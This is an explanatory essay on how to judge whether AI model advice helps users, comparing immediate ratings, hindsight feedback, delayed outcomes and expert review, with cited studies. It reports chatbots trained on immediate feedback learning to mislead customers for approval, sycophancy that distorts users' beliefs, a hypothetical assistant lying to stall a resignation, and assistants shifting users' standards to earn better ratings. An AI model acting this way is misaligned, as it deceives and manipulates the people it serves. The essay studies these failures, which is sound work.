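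Training one small chatbot on immediate feedback raised simulated customers' average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered their average utility to −0.71. When it was trained instead on feedback given after customers saw simulated consequences, average utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model, a less accurate predictor, simulated those consequences. Rough predictions were enough because the chatbot couldn't make the predicted outcomes better by misleading the customer.

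Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot, each on 100 people. Participants asked about the product, decided whether to buy it and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, while the others received no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

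| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Later rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. Its later ratings were higher by more than a point. Later ratings and utility agree partly by design, because both depend on whether the product had the required feature. The result is still useful, because people who discovered a false claim could have blamed themselves or the shop, but they lowered their ratings of the chatbot.

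Immediate ratings also seemed to mean different things for the two chatbots. They correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not detectably for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). This is probably because customers of a truthful chatbot are pleased when it finds them a suitable product, while customers of a misleading one can be just as pleased by a false claim. The validity of a rating therefore depends on what people are rating, even when the question and scale are the same. The evidence is limited, because about 100 people used each chatbot and the researchers don't report testing whether the two correlations differed.

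If the difference is real, a developer could find that immediate ratings of a truthful chatbot track utility, then train the chatbot on those ratings until they stop tracking it. The invented candid and pleasing assistants showed the opposite pattern because the candid assistant's most useful responses annoyed people, whereas the truthful chatbot's answers hardly affected its ratings.

### Good advice that leaves no evidence

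The shopping experiment is therefore better evidence about flattery than about frustrating help. People lowered their rating of a chatbot that had pleased them, but the average for the truthful chatbot only moved from 3.69 to 3.71, so the experiment doesn't show people raising their rating of one that had annoyed them.

The people who bought nothing were often in the position most like the founder's. A customer who hears that none of the televisions has 8K leaves without one and never learns whether the chatbot was right. The same happens outside experiments when a warning works. If the founder corrects her revenue figure before the meeting, the investor finds no error, and the founder may go on thinking that the assistant made a fuss about nothing. A founder who leaves the error in learns why it mattered.

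We can work out how much this matters for the two invented assistants. In the 100 conversations where they differ, users rate the candid assistant 2 and the pleasing one 4.5. Suppose that users who later discover the truth switch to the other rating. Let c be the share of the candid assistant's users who discover that it was right, and p the share of the pleasing assistant's users who discover that it was wrong. Their average later ratings are then

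candid: 2 + 2.5c
pleasing: 4.5 − 2.5p.

The candid assistant scores higher only if c + p is greater than 1, where c is the share of its users who learn that it was right and p is the share of users misled by the pleasing assistant who find out. If c is only 20%, p must be more than 80%. Asking users again later doesn't help if most of them have learned nothing new.

Customers can also be content with a product because they never hear about a better one. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the simulated customer bought it. The chatbot's training had covered only what happened with the product the customer chose, so it did little to reward mentioning a cheaper one. The buyer would be satisfied with the dishwasher despite paying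 $180 too much. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and also trained chatbots with full information about every option.

Similarly, a founder who got the blunt correction may be grateful for it for years without realizing that the assistant could also have tidied her page.

### Harm that users don't notice

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations. They sampled more than 500,000 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to check for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They also used it to check for signs that any of these had happened.

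Anthropic illustrates the three risks with someone deciding whether to quit a job. An assistant could mislead them about their suitability for other roles. It could lead them to put job titles or pay above the creative fulfillment they really care about. Or it could write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they could send the letter unchanged.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where there were signs that the harm had occurred, approval fell below average for value judgements and actions but stayed above average for false beliefs.

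The likely reason is that people regret advice only when they discover it was bad. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, saw it go badly and came back to complain. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement also suffered, in some cases losing money or relationships, but most of them still believed the theories and so had no reason to regret the advice.

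The same could happen to the man who suspects his partner. If an assistant wrongly assures him that she is having an affair and he leaves her, he may later be more confident in that mistaken belief than he was at first, and thank the assistant for its help.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048% and of action distortion in 0.018%. Belief distortion, which users tended not to regret, was therefore more than twice as common as action distortion, which they tended to regret. The true ratio could be quite different, because the researchers could only see signs that appeared in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone who regretted a message but never returned to say so.

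The approval figures have other weaknesses. The researchers often used expressions of regret to help identify harm to judgements and actions, so low approval in those groups partly reflects how they selected the conversations. They also detected no actual harm to value judgements in the larger sample, which makes the approval rate for that group harder to interpret. Finally, a risk of harm doesn't always lead to harm. Some people who ask for a complete draft of a difficult message are well served by getting one, so their thumbs-ups may be deserved.

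The low approval does show that some users change their minds when things go wrong. The way the researchers chose the conversations is less likely to explain the result for false beliefs. That result is also more worrying for anyone hoping that users will eventually report their own mistakes.

### Approval that the advice itself produced

A developer could try to solve the problem of undiscovered facts by telling users what they missed and then asking them to rate again. A debate about paternalism contains a similar idea. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own welfare, and tries to justify some such acts by the person's actual consent. Her condition, which Van De Veer (1979) quotes in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, allows the consent to come after the act. The condition can also be met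 if the person would consent when asked or after learning some relevant fact.

The assistant doesn't need the employee's consent to advise him to wait, because that advice isn't coercion. If he later approves of the advice, his approval may show that it was good for him, but the advice may also have changed how he judges it.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, considers the extreme case of a mad scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what he does to them. Their approval is obviously worthless. A more realistic example is a cult that raises children to accept its restrictions. Yet ordinary parents also restrict their children and teach them the values that later lead them to approve of the restrictions, and few people think this approval is worthless.

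Chwang says that if someone had a view before the brainwashing, that view should count for more than the one it produced. If they never had an earlier view, as with young children, he says their approval can count only if it results from their own reasoning rather than bypassing it. He admits that he leaves the boundary between the two unclear.

This distinction gives sensible answers about the employee in simple cases. Suppose he waits, checks his bank balance and decides that resigning would have been rash. The assistant gave him time to think, and his approval is good evidence that waiting helped. Suppose instead that an assistant spends several weeks telling him no other firm would hire him, and he stays out of fear and thanks it for saving him from a disaster. His thanks are poor evidence that staying helped him, because he would probably have felt the same whether or not other firms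 wanted him.

Many real conversations will fall between these cases. An assistant might accurately describe a weak job market but forget to mention the employee's unusual skills. One way to test his approval is to tell him what the assistant left out and see whether he changes his mind. This is close to Carter's condition about learning a relevant fact, but someone has to know which fact to tell him.

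A lack of later approval isn't decisive either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses a man whom others stop from crossing an unsafe bridge. Even if he condemns them for it, they weren't necessarily wrong to stop him. The employee could likewise resent the advice for months because a recruiter called the next day with a job for anyone who could start at once. Nobody could have known about the call, so it doesn't affect whether the advice was beneficial on average.

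### Gratitude and consent

The wording of a later question also matters, because people can be glad of an outcome and still object to how it came about. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws his bag into a river, when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. Chwang can be glad that the bag is gone and still demand compensation. He can also consent to something he doesn't want, such as eating at a friend's favorite restaurant instead of his own. He therefore distinguishes consent from gratitude, and understands consent as not minding what someone did, in the sense of giving up any claim against them.

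The employee whose assistant falsely claimed it couldn't write letters after ten at night may be glad that he still has a job but object to the lie. A developer could ask him whether he is glad that he didn't resign, which is closer to a question about benefit, and whether he minds how the assistant treated him, which is closer to one about respect. The developer shouldn't use a single rating for both.

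Even the first question doesn't quite measure benefit, which depends on how well a response could have been expected to turn out. Chwang was glad because of a lucky accident. If the employee resigns at eleven and a better firm hires him the next morning, he will probably be pleased with the assistant that wrote the letter. Another user with the same savings and prospects may be out of work for a year. A single later judgement therefore reflects luck as well as the quality of the advice. Averaging over many similar users removes much of the luck, but not the errors that most of them share, such as never discovering that a warning was right.

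### How long to wait before asking

The longer a developer waits, the more consequences users can take into account. Liang and colleagues put a limit on what an early judgement can miss. Let γ be the weight of each period relative to the one before, and let N be the number of periods after which the user judges. The later periods can account for at most

γ^(N + 1)

of the largest possible difference in utility between two assistants. If γ is 0.9 and each period is a month, this is about 25% after a year and 2% after three years.

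The result assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. In practice, people's preferences change, so a user who waits longer to judge has more information but is also more likely to judge by different preferences.

Their opinions may also change more than once. Chwang discusses the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff's question of what we should say if someone is grateful for an intervention and later regrets it. The employee might be furious with the assistant that night and grateful the next morning, then wish a year later, still in the same job, that he had sent the letter. Whether a developer concludes that the advice was good would then depend on whether they survey users the next day or a year later.

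Chwang replies that people also change their minds before an intervention, so the puzzle isn't unique to later consent. He mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal to rely on the most voluntary decision, such as one made while calm and sober. That favors the employee's view at breakfast over his view at midnight, but doesn't help with a calm regret a year later. Chwang also doubts that a person's most lucid judgement should always decide the matter. He imagines a creature who happily wears a red hat all its life, except for five minutes of unusual clarity in which it finds the hat demeaning and asks never to wear it again.

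Memory is another problem. Chwang quotes another critic, Peter Gardner, on people's tendency to remember the past as more pleasant than it was and to dismiss what they suffered when young. Chwang points out that people can be just as unrealistic about the future, so this doesn't rule out later consent in principle, but it does affect measurement. A founder's immediate rating of the blunt correction reflects how upset she was but not how much it helped. If she has since forgotten how upset she was, her later rating will leave that out.

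### People who adapt to what they get

Sometimes people come to want less because they can't have more. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. The usual example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the employee stays in his job, he may say after six months that he never really wanted the promotion. If he resigns and struggles to find work, he may say that he never cared about money.

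If he would have approved of either response, we can't use his approval to judge which was better. A developer couldn't fix this by randomly assigning some users to an assistant that advises waiting and others to one that writes the letter. Both groups might be equally satisfied a year later because each had adapted to its situation. The developer would then conclude that the advice made no difference, even if one group had given up much more than the other.

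The employee may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as watching his colleague in the new role and learning that it is mostly meetings. One way to distinguish learning from adaptation is for the firm to offer him a similar promotion. If he accepts immediately, he probably still wanted it, but if he turns it down after thinking about it, his new opinion deserves more weight. Some adaptation may also be good for him, since on a hedonistic theory, having less doesn't make a man worse off if he has become happy with it.

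Adaptation differs from a transformative experience, which teaches people what a kind of life is like and also changes what they care about. Suppose the employee resigns and retrains as a nurse. A year later, he hardly thinks about rank and is glad he left. Had he stayed, he might have become a manager who enjoys running a department and is glad he didn't leave. Each version of him would judge sincerely and know his own life well, but neither would know the other's from the inside. Rosati's objection that no single advisor could fully appreciate two very different lives also applies to them.

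This objection is much stronger when later judgement is used to decide whether he should resign than when it is used to decide whether he should wait until morning. One night gives him time to calm down and look at his savings, but it is unlikely to change what he wants from life. His judgement the next morning therefore avoids most of the problem, though it comes too early to take account of what happens in the year ahead.

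### Assistants that change the user's standards

An assistant could also improve its later ratings by changing what the user cares about. Hindsight stops an assistant from gaining by misleading users about the consequences, but if the assistant can make users easier to satisfy, they will still rate the same consequences more highly.

Suppose the employee judges a job by its security and creativity. Staying scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, while leaving scores 3 and 8. He initially gives creativity 70% of the weight and security 30%. Over several months, an assistant persuades him to reverse those weights.

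| Choice | Score by his original standard | Score by his new standard |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Leaving | 6.5 | 4.5 |

If he stays, his later judgement rises from 4.5 to 6.5, although the job has not improved. He is then as satisfied as he would have been if he had left and kept his original standard. He also has no reason to complain, because he no longer holds the standard by which he might have objected. Sharma and colleagues similarly compare distorted values to how people can lose themselves in a relationship and realize it only years later.

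Judging the assistant only by the employee's original standard would prevent it from gaining by changing that standard. But it would also give the assistant no credit if he had changed his mind for good reasons, such as now having a child to support. Judging it only by his new standard would reward it for changing him. A developer could instead require a response to be better by both standards, which would protect him from manipulation without ignoring what he has learned. In his case, though, leaving is better by the original standard and staying is better by the new one, so neither choice would pass.

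## Outcomes measured later

Delayed outcomes can be task results, such as an exam mark, or the user's later behavior or well-being. If the employee stays in his job, he may come to approve of staying simply because he stayed, but that change of attitude won't affect his bank balance.

A task result is the best measure for the founder. An accountant can check within a day whether the page that reached the investor still counts the $25,000 twice. For the employee, the only task is writing the letter, and finishing it doesn't show whether he should have sent it. His behavior that night shows whether the advice changed what he did, but whether the change was good for him depends on his finances and well-being over the following year.

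For the man who suspects his partner, a task result would be misleading. The task was to read her messages, so success would mean that the refusal had failed. Whether he read them anyway matters mainly for her privacy. Only his later well-being bears directly on whether the refusal benefited him, and a questionnaire about it has some of the weaknesses of a later rating, because he could adapt to a bad relationship and report that his life is going well.

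### Teachers whom students underrate

Some of the best evidence on how ratings compare with later outcomes comes from education, because universities record both how students rate their teachers and how those students do afterwards.

The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to the professors who teach its compulsory courses. All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams, and each professor grades the same question for every student. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus, even if they had a bad professor or plan to major in the humanities. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007 to compare three measures of a calculus professor: students' evaluations, their results in calculus and their results in the later courses.

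Professors with better evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Carrell and West ranked the professors by students' ratings of how effectively they had facilitated learning. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking by later results. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus results.

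If later results reflect benefit, students gave lower ratings to the professors who helped them more, which makes this a case of frustrating help. But a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or in later courses. Carrell and West also reported in a 2008 version of the paper, which covered more subjects, that evaluations were "poor predictors" of later results, a weaker finding than the negative relationship in calculus.

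The cause is uncertain. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it while the others aimed for deeper understanding. Students may therefore have given higher ratings because of good grades, without disliking the better teaching itself.

The calculus exam also measured an outcome, but it too favored professors whose students did worse later. Students with the same calculus mark could expect different later results depending on who had taught them, so the mark failed the Prentice condition as a surrogate for later learning.

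Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested more directly whether students dislike teaching that helps them. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. In one class, one group worked on problems together before the instructor explained the solution, while the other heard a fluent lecture that went straight through the same problems. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on another topic. Both methods used the same slides and handouts.

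After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. The researcher who wrote the tests hadn't seen the course materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after working on the problems themselves than after a lecture, but they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the lectures as better instruction and said they would prefer all their physics classes taught that way.

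Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to effort, which students took as a sign that they were learning less. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* adds that, in interviews, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. The founder might react similarly to a correction that sends her back to her spreadsheet the night before a meeting.

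This is the clearest example of frustrating help among the studies compared here, because the same students received the same information in two ways and preferred the way that taught them less. Its weakness is that students took the test straight after class, so the experiment doesn't show that they still knew more weeks later. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students can discover the value of active classes over a semester, in which case their ratings might improve.

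### AI help and its aftermath

An assistant can also please people without doing them any good. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied high school students who practiced math with GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey took part in fall 2023. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions. Some students practiced with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

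KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse on the test. Those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more than the control group and scored about the same on the test. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

GPT Base seemed useful but left students worse off than practicing alone, so it is a case of pleasant help that failed. GPT Tutor withheld answers and left students better off than GPT Base did, but it would count as frustrating help only if students also liked it less.

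A current model would get more of the problems right, but this might not protect students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. If so, students were harmed by not doing the work themselves, and a more reliable model would make that work even easier to avoid.

Trials of personal advice can't end with a test, so researchers usually ask people how they are doing. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, eight of which discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the ninth discussed hobbies. Everyone answered questionnaires about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight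 after it, and two to three weeks later.

About 75% of those who discussed a problem said at follow-up that they had taken the assistant's advice. Straight after the conversation, the problem group's well-being was 0.09 points lower than the hobby group's on a combined questionnaire score. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. When the researchers asked at follow-up whether the advice had made participants feel better, the two groups gave much the same answers.

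The advice was thus less pleasant than a chat about hobbies, but it had no detectable benefit, so it isn't an example of the right help frustrating the user. The trial can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation, because every participant had one. Most of the problems had fairly low stakes, and the researchers filtered out harmful responses before participants could see them. One conversation about a minor problem may be too little to change a general well-being score. Advice that stopped someone from resigning without savings could have a much larger effect.

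In the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants had repeated conversations with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant about topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than the neutral group did. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The neutral assistant was a mild case of frustrating help, since people appreciated it less but did slightly better on this outcome. However, social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the groups did not differ detectably in time spent with others or general mood.

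### Good advice with a bad result

These studies compare average outcomes. One person's outcome can be a poor guide to the quality of the advice they received, even when researchers measure that outcome perfectly.

Suppose a user asks whether to stake $10,000 on a friend's restaurant. There is a 30% chance that he gains $12,000 and a 70% chance that he loses $8,000. His expected result is

0.3 × $12,000 − 0.7 × $8,000 = −$2,000.

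Advice against investing is worth $2,000 to him on average. But in 30% of cases the restaurant does well, and the advice appears to have cost him $12,000. A developer who judged each response by its outcome would record this good advice as a mistake in those cases.

Averaging over similar cases helps. With ten separate restaurants with the same odds, the investments would make an overall profit about 15% of the time, so the advice would still look wrong fairly often. With a hundred restaurants, that would fall to about 1%.

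People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by describing identical decisions with different outcomes. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated this and other decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said they shouldn't still showed the bias in their ratings.

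Participants judging medical cases might suspect that the doctor knew more than the description mentions, so another experiment used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Likewise, people would probably think less of the advice given to the user who stayed out of the restaurant if they saw the restaurant full every night.

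The bias also appeared in a larger sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of successful and failed operations differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original. The same bias can affect users who rate advice in hindsight and developers who read reports of what happened to those users.

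Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant to judging a decision. If we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. We can also learn the odds from outcomes when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. If 60 out of 100 of the restaurant investments made money, the assistant's estimate of a 30% chance and its advice would almost certainly both be wrong.

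An outcome closer to the response depends less on luck. Whether the founder removes the double count from her page depends mostly on the correction and on her, but getting the investment also depends on the investor's mood, the competition and interest rates. The investment matters more to her life, though, so a researcher who chooses the less noisy outcome has to assume more about how that outcome affects her.

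### How many people a comparison needs

The usual way to remove the effect of luck is to assign many people at random to one of two assistants and compare their average outcomes. This also lets researchers estimate how a group would have done with different responses, which they can't learn from one person's outcome.

Small effects require very large groups. Let d be the true difference between two groups in standard deviations, and let n be the number of people in each. The observed difference then has a standard error of √(2/n). Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, which requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors. Therefore

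n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, like the one in the physics classes, takes about 76 people per group (16 / 0.46²). An effect of 0.05, the size of the difference a better calculus professor made, needs 6,400 per group.

An assistant's handling of frustrating cases will usually have an even smaller effect on the average user. Suppose it changes outcomes by 0.05 standard deviations in 1% of conversations and has no effect in the rest. If researchers follow up a random sample of users after one conversation each, the average effect is 0.0005 standard deviations, and they need 64 million people in each group. If they instead identify users like the founder from their requests and assign only those users to the two assistants, they again need only 6,400 in each group. They have to select these users before the assistants respond, or the two groups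 may no longer be comparable.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. On the figures used earlier, a blunt correction helps a founder who has counted revenue twice by 12 points and harms her twin by 23. If an assistant corrected both kinds of founder, and about 66% of those it corrected had made the error, the average benefit would be zero. A developer might conclude that corrections make no difference, when they have large effects on both kinds of founder and the assistant needs to get better at telling them apart. Luettgau and colleagues checked for something similar by counting people whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. The share was about 6% to 8% in every group, so the advice did not seem to be harming a minority while helping others.

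Comparing users who followed advice with users who ignored it is cheaper than running a trial, but it can't reliably show whether the advice helped. People who act on suggestions may have been more ready to improve their lives anyway, or more inclined to report good news. In the same trial, people who followed advice about their problems improved by 0.11 points more than those who didn't, but among people who had only discussed hobbies, following the assistant's suggestions was associated with 0.17 points more improvement.

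Even a randomized trial measures an effect only relative to the alternative it tests. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, particularly when the topic was negative. Luettgau and colleagues found that people felt worse after discussing a problem with a chatbot than after discussing a hobby with one. Both results can be true because the chatbot conversations were compared with different alternatives. A developer could not use either comparison to decide whether to release a candid assistant or a pleasing one.

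### People who don't come back

Researchers can only measure later outcomes for people they can still reach. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, 439 (37.1%) completed the second. At that rate, a trial that needs 6,400 people in each group at the end has to start with about 17,250 in each.

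When users drop out of a follow-up survey, which users drop out matters more than how many. Suppose two assistants are equally good for employees who want to resign, and a year later 600 out of every 1,000 users of either one are doing well. Among users of the assistant that advises waiting, 40% answer the survey, both of those doing well and of those doing badly. Among users of the assistant that writes the letter at once, 40% of those doing well answer, but only 20% of those doing badly, because some are embarrassed about having resigned. For every 1,000 users of the second assistant, 240 who are doing well and 80 who aren't reply, so 75% seem to be doing well, compared with 60% for the first. Randomly assigning users to the assistants doesn't prevent this error, because the difference in who answers arises after assignment.

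If 32% of one group and 40% of the other respond to a follow-up, the comparison between them could be biased. Equal rates would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out bias, since different kinds of people could have left each group. *Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to match. The adjustment depends on assumptions about why people leave, which are hard to check because the people who left didn't respond.

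The Air Force Academy largely avoided losing track of its students because they had to take the later courses. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but only had to keep them for two to three weeks. A developer who wants to know how the employee's next year goes can't require him to return, and has to follow him for longer than three weeks.

### When to measure

When outcomes are measured can affect the result as well as the number of replies. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single session with a chatbot that questioned people's beliefs about their breakup reduced their distress. After a month, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group, a smaller difference than after seven days. Both groups kept improving between the two dates, as one would expect if heartbreak fades.

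A month of feeling less miserable is a benefit even if it doesn't last. If the groups eventually became equal, a researcher who measured distress only after a year would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had done nothing.

Measuring too early causes the opposite mistake. A calculus exam made some professors look effective even though their students struggled later. If the employee resigns, he might spend four months worrying about rent and then find a job that suits him for ten years. A survey after three months would support the advice to wait, but one after three years would support writing the letter.

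Repeated surveys are better than one because a researcher can add up the good and bad periods instead of comparing a single day. But they cost more, and people have more chances to stop replying. Later outcomes also depend on more things unrelated to the assistant, such as illness or a new manager, and this variation makes a small effect harder to detect.

The best date to measure an outcome depends on how the response is supposed to help. A corrected spreadsheet should prove useful within days or weeks, when the investor's accountant reads it, while career advice may take years. A developer should choose the date before seeing any results, because someone who could choose between the three-month and three-year surveys afterward could defend either assistant.

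### Refusals and harm that doesn't happen

A good refusal often helps by preventing harm, which leaves researchers no event to record. If an assistant declines to recommend a dangerous crash diet and the user stays healthy, that outcome doesn't show whether the refusal helped. The user might have stayed healthy anyway, or might have found the same diet on a website and followed it without harm.

A large enough trial can detect the harm that refusals prevent by comparing rates between groups. Suppose 2% of people would become ill if the assistant described the diet and 1% if it refused. A trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But researchers would have to give half of these people a diet that they expected to make some of them ill. No ethics committee should approve that, and the objection grows stronger as the request becomes more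 harmful. Luettgau and colleagues screened out harmful responses for this kind of reason, so careful trials will provide the least outcome data on the most important refusals.

Researchers could instead compare users before and after a developer changes its policy on diets, or compare users of two assistants that already have different policies. These comparisons expose nobody to extra danger, but users are not randomly assigned, so the groups may differ in ways the policy did not cause. For example, people who want a crash diet may move to whichever assistant will provide one.

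The harm from a wrong refusal is easier to see. When the assistant refuses to help the man whose partner is in hospital find the message from her employer, both of them know he didn't find it. If a developer collects reports of what happened after refusals, it will receive many like his and hardly any from people who are glad they never started a diet. Unless it allows for this, it will overestimate how many of its refusals were mistaken. Reports from after the assistant complied have the opposite bias, because someone who became ill on a diet it provided is more likely to write in than someone who lost a little weight.

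The suspicious man's case raises a problem that a larger sample won't fix. Suppose a survey finds that users who were refused help are more likely to still be with their partners a year later than users who received it. That doesn't show the refusal helped them, because some of those partners are having affairs and some of the users are miserable. The refusal also protected the partners' privacy, which a survey of users wouldn't measure.

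### Choosing which outcome counts

The outcome a researcher chooses to measure can determine which response is judged better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. The app improved positive feelings relative to a control group but had no detectable effect on negative ones such as anxiety and anger. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether one thinks a good life is mainly a cheerful one or cares most about relieving suffering.

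One objection to using outcomes in place of ratings is that researchers still have to decide what is good for the user. A researcher who measures benefit by an employee's salary assumes that money matters more to the employee than creative work, and one who measures it by whether a suspicious man's relationship lasted assumes that the relationship was worth keeping. Anyone can check these results, but the researcher has judged on the user's behalf that they represent a benefit.

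A researcher can reply that the choice of outcome is at least open to inspection. If researchers specify in a trial protocol that the main outcome is debt after twelve months, a reader who disagrees with this choice can object before the results are in. A thumbs-down also depends on what the user cares about, but doesn't record what that was. The choice of outcome is also hardly controversial in cases like the founder's, where the theories of well-being agree.

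Users could also choose which outcomes are measured. Before giving any advice, the assistant could ask the employee what he would want to be true in a year, and the researcher could later check whether it was. This would respect his priorities better than a standard questionnaire, but he would be choosing his goals at eleven at night, just after losing a promotion. If the researcher waits until the employee has calmed down, or gives more weight to the goals he would endorse with more information, the researcher is again deciding which of the employee's wishes count.

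Reporting several outcomes separately postpones the problem of weighing them against each other. A developer could learn that employees who waited had $4,000 more in savings after a year but were less satisfied with their work. To choose between the two assistants, the developer would still have to decide how much satisfaction $4,000 is worth.

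## Assessment by experts

An accountant who reads the founder's conversation has no pitch to defend and can recognize the double count she missed. Nobody has to wait a year for the accountant's opinion. Experts can also assess cases where an experiment would be unethical. For example, a doctor can say how dangerous a crash diet is without anyone following it.

### Accuracy, professional standards and benefit

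An expert might judge whether a response is accurate, whether it meets professional standards, or whether it benefits this particular user. In the founder's case, accuracy depends on whether the $25,000 appears twice in the books. Professional standards cover how an accountant should raise the problem, such as by naming the entries and asking about them before announcing a loss. To judge benefit, the accountant would also need to know when the founder meets the investor, how likely she is to act on the correction, and what the assistant would otherwise have written.

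How well a response meets professional standards can differ from how much it helps the user. Correcting a harmless rounding error the night before the meeting might be accurate and professional but leave the founder slightly worse off. The blunt correction might fall short of an accountant's standards of tact, yet it leaves her 12 points better off than silence would.

Accuracy and professional standards are still evidence of benefit, since many of those standards exist to protect clients. They are weaker evidence when benefit depends on facts about the user that the expert doesn't have. An accountant might need invoices and bank statements to tell which of the two founders counted revenue twice and which had sound figures. A career adviser who reads the employee's messages probably won't learn how much he has saved, and no professional can tell from a conversation whether the suspicious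 man's partner is having an affair.

Developers could collect more of these facts, though people would lose some privacy. The founder might happily send her invoices to an accountant, but the partner never agreed to let a panel of experts discuss her messages.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Someone who scores hundreds of conversations will often rely on quick impressions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) ask when such impressions are trustworthy. Klein had spent his career studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

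Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognize infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complex for anyone to predict.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them with the typhoid he had predicted.

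An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do, and he still felt this way after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

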